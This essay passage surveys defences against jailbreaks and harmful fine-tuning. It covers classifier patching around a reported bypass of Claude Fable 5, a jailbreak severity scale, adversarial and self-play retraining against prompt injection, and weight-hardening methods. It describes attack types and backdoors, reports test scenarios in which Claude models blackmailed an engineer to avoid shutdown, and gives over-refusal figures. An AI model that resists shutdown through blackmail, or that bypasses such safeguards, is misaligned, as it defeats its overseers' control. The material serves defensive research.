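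Anthropic puts the cost of the final version at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence on cost and false alarms is good, and the last refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic. The evidence that the final version is harder to break than the others is weaker than it looks in the table. If attempts were independent, a system with the first generation's rate of flaws would still yield one flaw or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The testers spent about 1,736 hours in total and took 30 hours to find the one flaw, which is a respectable result, but one flaw is too few to establish a rate.

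### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The most complete real-world example of a patch began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to a small group of trusted partners because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic relied on classifiers to make the public version safe. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

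Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on Friday afternoon the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat.

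The formal order came at 5:21 that afternoon. Issued under export-control law, it barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using the two models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The government blames Anthropic. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks thought it hard to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere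 would obtain the models' abilities, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and that it needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

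Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the bypass as narrow, and the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor, already known and possible to find with other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company argued that recalling models over findings of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Its first statement mentioned only that vulnerabilities had been found. On 30 June, Anthropic also mentioned the exploit code and reported that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

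Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity so far. Its claim is specific and others can test it. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But the government's complaint was partly about how Anthropic responded to the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing the bypass as an isolated case.

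Neither side questioned patching as the remedy. Sacks said that the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. The two sides disagreed over whether the model should stay available until then. Anyone who relies on patches needs a policy on availability while a fix is being made, because patching after each discovery means expecting another bypass.

### What the patch changed

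Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong.

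The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers return to Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) noted that its letter did not mention Fable 5. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before others raised them. The 19 days included a good deal of negotiation, so they are only an upper limit on the engineering time.

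The 99% figure is comparable to the 99.6% that Peng and colleagues measured on unaltered strategies. A rate for altered versions of the Amazon technique would be more informative, but Anthropic has not given one.

The extra false alarms come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the threshold to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some harmless ones. A bypass that shifts the effective threshold slightly then releases only requests from this margin, most of which are harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and ranks it below both universal jailbreaks and narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour.

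Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the Amazon bypass falls within that margin. This is convincing for the vulnerabilities, because Anthropic considers finding flaws that other tools can find a low-risk use. It is less clear for the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use that it means to block. In its defence, Anthropic points out that weaker models could write the same code.

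Filters with a wide safety margin block harmless requests every day, whether or not anyone is attacking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. In a small self-published test, seconds0 found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, including all 15 on high-school biology, while Opus 4.8 answered every one. The sample is too small to give a reliable overall rate, but the biology result fits Anthropic's own statement that it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It did so because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon and its classifier could not yet tell such requests from ordinary ones.

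In August, Anthropic narrowed that filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, though it still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The same method is used to close holes in a filter, and using it to narrow one supports the argument that a developer can start with a crude, broad block and refine it later. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no success rate for attacks on it, so the effect of the change on security is unknown. The company still runs classifiers of this kind on Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and says it is still working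 to reduce false alarms.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Sacks saw the bypass as access to a cyberweapon, while Anthropic saw it as routine defensive work. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | Scores high when | Scores low when |
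|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or speeds experts up considerably | The attacker could get the same from existing tools, including weaker models |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It succeeds on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
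| Discoverability | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the final level, for instance because no patch will be available soon, but they may not lower it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

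Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave no capability gain, which would make it CJS-0, while by Sacks's account the gain was large. The scale doesn't settle their dispute, but it reduces much of it to what an attacker could already do with other tools, which testers can check. A weakness of the scale is that the comparison includes other companies' models, so a failure that every developer shares would count as no gain, however dangerous the ability. Governments may also be reluctant to adopt a standard drafted mainly by the companies it would be used to judge.

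### Whether patches can keep up

The main objection to patching is that each patch covers only the reported technique and perhaps its close relatives, so an attacker can keep trying others until one works. Filters generalise poorly to unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model, caught 50%, 20% and 12% of the attacks in three classes of jailbreak that its developers had not prepared it for. Peng and colleagues concede that people who know how a developer generates its variants may be able to design attacks that exploit the method. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

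Supporters of patching reply that they never promised to stop every attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce, and to catch the ones that succeed through monitoring. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to make that monitoring possible, though it admits the policy hurts its relationship with customers. An attacker then has to find a new method and finish the work with it before the developer notices and repairs the filter.

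That is a stronger defence against long projects than against short ones. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which a weapon takes N steps and the attacker needs the model's help with each. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% at each step, and the steps are independent, then

chance of detailed answers at every step = 0.6^N

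For ten steps that is about 0.6%. But the steps would not be independent for someone with a universal jailbreak, and partial answers may be enough for a person with some training. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

The argument for quick patching fails when a single answer is enough to do the damage. Peng and colleagues say that patching alone may be inadequate in such cases, and a working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software could be one of them. Quick patching also depends on developers acting promptly on reports and on attackers having to go through the developer's filter, which anyone with the weights can avoid. The Fable 5 case was also favourable because the people who found the bypass wanted it closed. A criminal group with the same method would have kept quiet, and Anthropic would have had to find the attack in its own logs.

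## The case for retraining the model on the attacks found

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 changed a classifier but not the model behind it. Supporters of retraining think this leaves the cause of the problem in place. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its work on the Gemini models, argues that outside filters are brittle and that the underlying fault is in the model, which confuses trusted instructions with untrusted data.

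The fault is easiest to see in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. The victim is the user, who asked for nothing harmful. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects has little to detect, because forwarding a tax return is harmless when the user requests it and theft when the instruction comes from a stranger's email. A model that kept track of whose instructions it was following would refuse because the request didn't come from the user, without needing a list of forbidden subjects. Similarly, a model that had learned why nobody should get help with a nerve agent ought to refuse whether the request came plainly, in code or as a story.

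### Training against the worst attack

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over a in A of L(M_θ(a(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is a harmful request, and yᵢ is the answer the developer wants, usually a refusal. An attack a rewrites the request, and A is the set of attacks the developer considers. M_θ(a(xᵢ)) is the model's response to the rewritten request. The loss L is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The inner step finds the attack that raises the loss most for each request, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

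Suppose the model easily resists two disguises of a request, with losses of 0.1 and 0.2, but a third disguise produces a loss of 5. The inner step picks the third, and training brings its loss down. A fourth disguise may now have the highest loss, so the search has to start again.

Developers can't follow the formula exactly, because nobody can search every possible text. They use the best attack they can find instead, and a model trained against a weak search learns to resist weak attacks. The formula also leaves out harmless requests, so developers have to mix some in, as they do when training filters, and the results depend heavily on how well they do so.

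### Letting the attacker learn

The simplest version of retraining uses a fixed collection of attacks from human testers, other models and real incidents. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out that such collections are small, so a model soon learns the patterns in them and stays vulnerable to other attacks. OpenAI, where they work, now trains attacker models too.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early form of the loop. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. An attacker model proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacker revises its proposal after reading a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. In one case, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's resignation to the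 chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks, giving priority to those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The company says this "burns in" resistance, but that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger attempt. It learns by self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. Each round goes as follows:

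1. The system picks a task, a defender model and one place that the attacker may alter, such as a single search result.
2. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
3. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place.
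5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.
6. Both models update their weights, and the next round begins.

The defender has to finish its task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. In early runs with one defender, the attacker kept repeating a narrow set of tricks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made it vary its methods. The whole run used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a GPT-5 model. OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that in one prompt injection test the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

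OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. To test whether the training also protected against unfamiliar attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of successful attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded from training one dataset in each area and all of agentic coding, where the model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and up to 89% in the best. Against one class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. After the researchers corrected one grading error, no attack from an existing human-written set succeeded.

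OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, those that arrive in the user's own message. This is the least informative of the figures, since GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and had finished its own training before GPT-5.6 existed. The held-out groups are a better guide, and the model still fails on them fairly often. For someone worried about nerve agents, a more serious limitation is that Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red less on jailbreaks that seek harmful content and on attacks that build up over several turns. Their results are good evidence that retraining works against prompt injection, but weaker evidence that it works against requests for dangerous knowledge.

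Google DeepMind used a similar loop for Gemini 2.5, with separate automated attackers. Its researchers generated varied conversations in which the model used tools, searched for injections that worked, and had the model write safe responses with the help of an explicit warning. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the attacks paired with the safe responses. Fresh attacks succeeded about 47 percentage points less often on average against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0. The gain extended to a calendar tool absent from the training data, though one method still succeeded 94.6% of the time on that tool. The two models also differ in other ways, so the average improvement can't all be attributed to adversarial training.

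### What further rounds add

Academic experiments are smaller but allow cleaner comparisons. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with a well-defended model. They used GPT-4o to extract attack strategies from ten research papers and gave these to a second model, which revised attacks that failed and trained on those that succeeded. They then trained the well-defended model to refuse the successful attacks, and repeated the process.

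The test used 100 harmful goals that neither side had trained on and allowed the attacker eight attempts at each. In the first round the attacker learned to succeed on 73% of the goals, and retraining cut this to 4%. In the second round a stronger attacker reached 9%, and retraining cut this to 7%. The second drop is only two goals, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement against this attacker came from the first round, partly from blocking one popular approach, fiction and role-play, which fell from about a quarter of successful strategies to under 5%.

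The pattern was different for a published attack that the researchers had left out of the process, which succeeded 100% of the time at the start, 96% after one round and 38% after two. Stopping after the first round would have left the model almost as vulnerable to it as before. However, these rates come from a strict set of rules for judging answers, and a language-model judge rated most of the attempts on the original model as failures, so the direction of the change is probably more reliable than its size.

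*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training against an attacker that keeps adapting works better than training on a fixed list of attacks. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, with the reasoning in each role hidden from the other. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, and it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless one.

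They support the method with a theorem. Let r be the defender's score, from −1 to 1, and suppose that a plain refusal scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender must score at least 0 on average, because otherwise it could switch to refusing everything. The attacker is already using its most damaging prompts, so no other prompt can push the score lower. It follows that

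r(prompt, defender's answer) ≥ 0 for every prompt

and that every answer is safe, at least in the view of the model that assigns the scores. The argument holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, and it inherits any mistakes in the scoring.

The experiments fall far short of that ideal, but they do favour training against an attacker that changes during training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful answers to 74.2% of a standard set of disguised requests. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%, with the same kind of helpfulness data mixed into both. Self-play also cut the success rate of an automated attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of a multi-turn attack fell only from 76% to 66%. The self-play stage took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, which is a modest increase for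 gains of this size.

### Training against disturbed activations

All of these methods depend on finding harmful prompts. Latent adversarial training skips that search and attacks the model's internal activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the network into two parts. The earlier layers, f, turn the text x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn those activations into an answer. The loss for a desired answer y is then

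ordinary adversarial training: L(g(f(a(x))), y)

latent adversarial training: L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Latent adversarial training adds a disturbance δ to the model's activations, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses an attack a that changes the text. The size of the disturbance is limited, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, because a large enough one could force the model to produce almost anything.

Earlier researchers chose δ to push the model away from the desired answer in any direction. Sheshadri and colleagues chose it to push the model towards a specific harmful answer ỹ:

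attacker: choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

trainer: change the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Because activations are continuous numbers, developers can use calculus to find the small change that would do the most damage, whereas a search over words has to try one substitution after another. The researchers also hoped that activations would represent harmful behaviour more abstractly than words do, so that training on a few disturbances would protect against many prompts nobody had thought of. They reported some success in using latent training to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a secret trigger is in the prompt. Developers who don't know the trigger can't include it in ordinary adversarial training, but latent training doesn't require it.

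To defend against jailbreaks, the researchers combined latent training with refusal training and with disturbances to the numbers that represent the input words. The table gives success rates for three kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing the opening of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Adding a computer-optimised string | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
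| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the older Llama-2-7B, latent training needed about nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, while a rival method that searched for hostile text needed more than 6,500 times as many. The original evidence suggested that latent training gave good protection for relatively little compute and a small loss of ability, but later tests were less favorable. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained on a different model eventually succeeded on 60% of its goals against a model with latent training. Latent training's effect on harmless requests turned out to be a larger problem.

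### Forgetting and over-refusal

Retraining sometimes makes a model lose an old lesson as it learns a new one, or refuse anything resembling an attack, as critics argue. The table gives percentages before and after training. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues.

| Training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of retraining | School mathematics | 75.4 | 68.5 |
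| Two rounds of retraining | Following precise instructions | 60.1 | 54.1 |
| Two rounds of retraining | One of two coding tests | 28.7 | 42.7 |
| Self-play alone, Qwen2.5 14B | Answers preferred to GPT-4o's | 36.9 | 21.0 |
| Self-play with ordinary conversations, Qwen2.5 14B | Answers preferred to GPT-4o's | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| Self-play with ordinary conversations, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers preferred to GPT-4o's | 24.7 | 21.4 |
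| Latent training, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests answered | 92.4 | 0.4 |
| Latent training, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless requests answered | 94.8 | 55.2 |

Wang and colleagues report that average helpfulness across 11 tests did not change, but scores fell by about seven points in mathematics and rose by 14 in one coding test. Customers who use the model for mathematics would notice the loss. To limit forgetting between rounds, the researchers started each round from the original model and trained it on the stored attacks, so damage did not accumulate. That works for a small model, but it takes more computation as the number of stored attacks grows.

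Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data is the usual remedy for a loss of helpfulness. Liu and colleagues added 30,000 harmless examples with answers from the original model. This restored Qwen's conversational quality but lost some of the safety gain. On the disguised requests, attacks succeeded 27.2% of the time with self-play alone and 37.2% with the conversations added. Llama still lost some quality, and it answered fewer of the harmless requests made to look like attacks, 93.6% compared with 98.4%.

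After latent training, the model Liu and colleagues tested answered only 0.4% of harmless requests, which makes it useless however well it resists jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their version of Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The difference may come from the questions, since Liu and colleagues used a set written to catch excessive caution, or from how each group carried out the training. Either way, the method seems to need careful adjustment for each model.

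Retraining can therefore cause over-refusal, but it does not always do so. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not start to refuse legitimate requests, but it gives no figures. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored level with other leading models on a public ranking by users. Neither company has described the losses from retraining as fully as the academic researchers have.

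### Training on the answer or on the reason

Supporters of retraining want a model that refuses for the right reason, but a falling attack success rate doesn't show that they have one. The model may only have learned to recognize the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a different kind of failure. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival system. These failures involved no attacker, but they raise the same question of how far training carries over.

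The team first generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts in which the assistant behaved equally well but also explained its values as it declined to misbehave, and this brought the rate down to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

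In a third dataset, which looked nothing like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on it also did better on a separate automated audit. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct rose to 19%, nearly its original level.

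Training directly on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct in the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had received such training and hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it improves the score developers use to detect a problem but does little to fix the problem.

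Training on broader material helped even when it contained no example conversations showing the right behaviour. Documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and further reinforcement learning did not undo the gain. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect, in which two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

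These findings support retraining but cast doubt on the usual method. Developers typically collect thousands of examples of one jailbreak and pair each with a refusal, which is much closer to the first, narrow remedy than to the ones that carried over. Kutasov and colleagues still think narrow training is sensible for blocking a specific, known jailbreak. Varied training that includes the reasons for the desired behavior is probably better for making a model resist attacks nobody has seen. But Kutasov and colleagues tested models in situations that tempted them to misbehave, and a person looking for a way past those reasons could be harder to resist.

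### Repairing a damaged model

Retraining can also restore safety that someone else's training has removed, but how well it works depends on how the safety was removed. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B unsafe in three ways: fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and erasing the refusal direction. All the altered models complied almost completely with harmful requests, scoring above 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

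The researchers then put the original model's refusal direction back. This largely repaired the models from which they had erased it, partly repaired those damaged by reinforcement learning, and had essentially no effect on the fine-tuned ones. A simple instruction to consider safety before answering also helped the models damaged by reinforcement learning more than the fine-tuned ones. It lowered the harmfulness score of the Qwen model damaged by reinforcement learning from 4.99 to 1.53, and that of the Llama model from 4.98 to 2.56. The fine-tuned models' scores barely changed, from 4.54 to 4.29 and from 4.83 to 4.78. Models damaged by reinforcement learning could still identify a request as harmful and describe how a safe assistant should respond, even as they complied with it.

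It is discouraging that the damage from fine-tuning resists repair, because fine-tuning is the most common form of tampering. But the fine-tuning in this study was unusually destructive. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 84.6% to 0.7%, whereas Lermen and colleagues had removed refusals from a much larger Llama model without any loss of ability. A less destructive attack might leave more of the original safety behaviour to recover.

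Yisen Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, is more hopeful about accidental damage. In models trained to reason at length, removing neurons associated with reasoning sharply reduced harmful answers, while removing random neurons made no difference. He concludes that the new skill masks the old safety mechanism without erasing it, which fits the thin-layer account of fine-tuning. His method, SafeReAct, trains a small add-on to realign the model's activations on harmful requests. It needs only the requests, not a set of model refusals. Wang reports that it also works on medical and financial models, preserves the model's reasoning ability and causes no significant increase in over-refusal.

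A company that has accidentally weakened its own model, or a provider that fine-tunes models for customers, could use either kind of repair before releasing the model.

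## The case for hardening the weights after pretraining

A developer can't repair a model whose weights are public or stolen, because the attacker trains it last. Supporters of hardening therefore want to prepare the weights in advance, so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or leaves the model useless. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that a model open to harmful fine-tuning is fundamentally unsafe, however sophisticated its other safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, add that tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company whose model is easy to corrupt may be liable for what others do with it.

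The protection doesn't have to be permanent to be worth having. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost, because for that much money they could train their own model without safeguards. Undoing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost $0.20, which is far below that limit. A defence that raised the cost even partway to the limit would stop many of the people who can now remove safeguards in an afternoon.

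Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a hardened model. It should take many more training steps to corrupt, keep its ordinary abilities, resist harmful examples that its developer never saw, and still learn harmless tasks. The last condition matters because many people download open-weight models to adapt them. A developer could achieve resistance alone by overwriting the weights with random numbers, but that would destroy the model's ordinary abilities.

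### Anchoring and self-destruction

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen hardening methods by which of these two properties they try to prevent. Twelve use anchoring, which aims to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Three use self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but makes it ruin the model's general ability.

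Zloczower and colleagues also reduce the fifteen training objectives to four templates. Every template includes an alignment loss:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

As before, θ stands for the model's weights. The safety loss L_s is high when the model fails to refuse harmful requests, and the capability loss L_c is high when it does badly on ordinary tasks. The templates also use the harmful loss L_h, which is high when the model predicts harmful answers poorly. An attacker fine-tunes the model to lower L_h.

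The stable-region template trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs it:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

The disturbance δ changes the weights or the activations, Δ is the set of disturbances the developer allows for, and λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. As in adversarial training, the developer trains against the most damaging disturbance found. The Vaccine method disturbs the activations, and SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights. LoX is meant to achieve a similar result without training, by moving the weights further in the main directions in which safety training moved them.

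The information-removal template tries to leave an attacker nothing to build on:

L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h)

D_h is a set of harmful requests and answers. The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss. R_purge measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations when it processes D_h, and α and β set the strength of the two terms.

The look-ahead template rehearses the attack:

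L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack fine-tunes a copy of the model on D_h for one or more steps, producing the attacked weights θ′. R, weighted by λ, penalizes whatever the developer doesn't want in the attacked copy. The method is a form of anchoring if R penalizes harmfulness, and a form of self-destruction if R penalizes good performance on ordinary tasks. CTRAP is an example of self-destruction because it trains the attacked copy to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation.

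The coupling template ties harmful learning to damage without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary examples, and L_couple is low when getting better at D_h would make the model worse at D_c. A method called SDD aims for the same effect through its training data, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. The hope is that anyone who trains this habit away will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

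The templates overlap. *AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, trains a second network to read the model's activations and produce a small harmful patch for the model's weights, while the model learns to stay safe with the patch applied. The patch can be seen as a disturbance or as a simulated attack, and Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the stable-region template in their table but under look-ahead in their text. Sanyal and colleagues report that the method is up to 27.4% more robust than rival methods against 52 attacks and loses less than 0.5% on tests of ability.

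### Rerouting harmful activations

Developers can use circuit breakers as a first layer beneath a method that resists fine-tuning. Circuit breakers are not among the fifteen methods themselves, because their designers were mainly concerned with jailbreaks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that countless prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model needs certain internal activations to write it, whatever the prompt. If training disrupts those activations, the developer doesn't have to foresee the prompt.

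The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. It uses one loss for harmful text and another for harmless text:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original activations, new activations)) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖original activations − new activations‖ on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the rerouting loss to 0 therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, so later layers can no longer use them. The retain loss keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses.

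A model that reliably refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations that need rerouting. To work around this, Zou and colleagues deleted the harmful requests from much of their training data and kept only the harmful answers, so the model processed those answers without a request to refuse.

They tested the result on a standard set of harmful requests, first put plainly and then under nine kinds of attack absent from the training. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B.

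| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the opening of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Adding a computer-optimised string | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Altering the numbers that represent the input words | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Altering the activations that control refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average, including plain requests | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The model's average on a set of ability tests fell only from 68.8% to 68.3%. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of attacks from 76.7% to 9.8%, while adversarial training against one type of attack left it at 31.7%. This is good evidence that acting on the activations protects against a wider range of prompts than training on examples of one attack. However, the method also raised Llama's refusals of ordinary user requests from 2.2% to 6.2%, a drawback that the ability tests don't measure.

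None of these attacks trained the model further. Two of them were severe tests that altered numbers inside the network, but only while the model was answering. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model with circuit breakers and an ordinary one, jailbreaks succeeded more often against the model with circuit breakers.

### Removing the structure that fine-tuning reuses

RepNoise, the method of Rosati and colleagues, does target fine-tuning. It tries to remove what the model needs for harmful answers instead of just hiding it. Its loss follows the information-removal template:

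loss = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

ℓ_stability is the model's ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, which training keeps low. ℓ_ascent is its prediction loss on harmful answers, which training raises. ℓ_noise is the distance between the model's activations on harmful text and random noise, so lowering it makes those activations look more and more like noise. As before, α and β set the strength of the terms.

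The noise term is there because raising the loss on harmful answers mainly changes the last layers. The earlier layers keep their structure, and a short run of fine-tuning can reconnect it. Rosati and colleagues draw on a result from information theory:

I(Y; X) ≤ I(Z; X)

A language model computes its output from its activations, so the output can't carry more information about a harmful input than the activations do. If the activations for harmful text are pure noise, the later layers can't produce a relevant answer.

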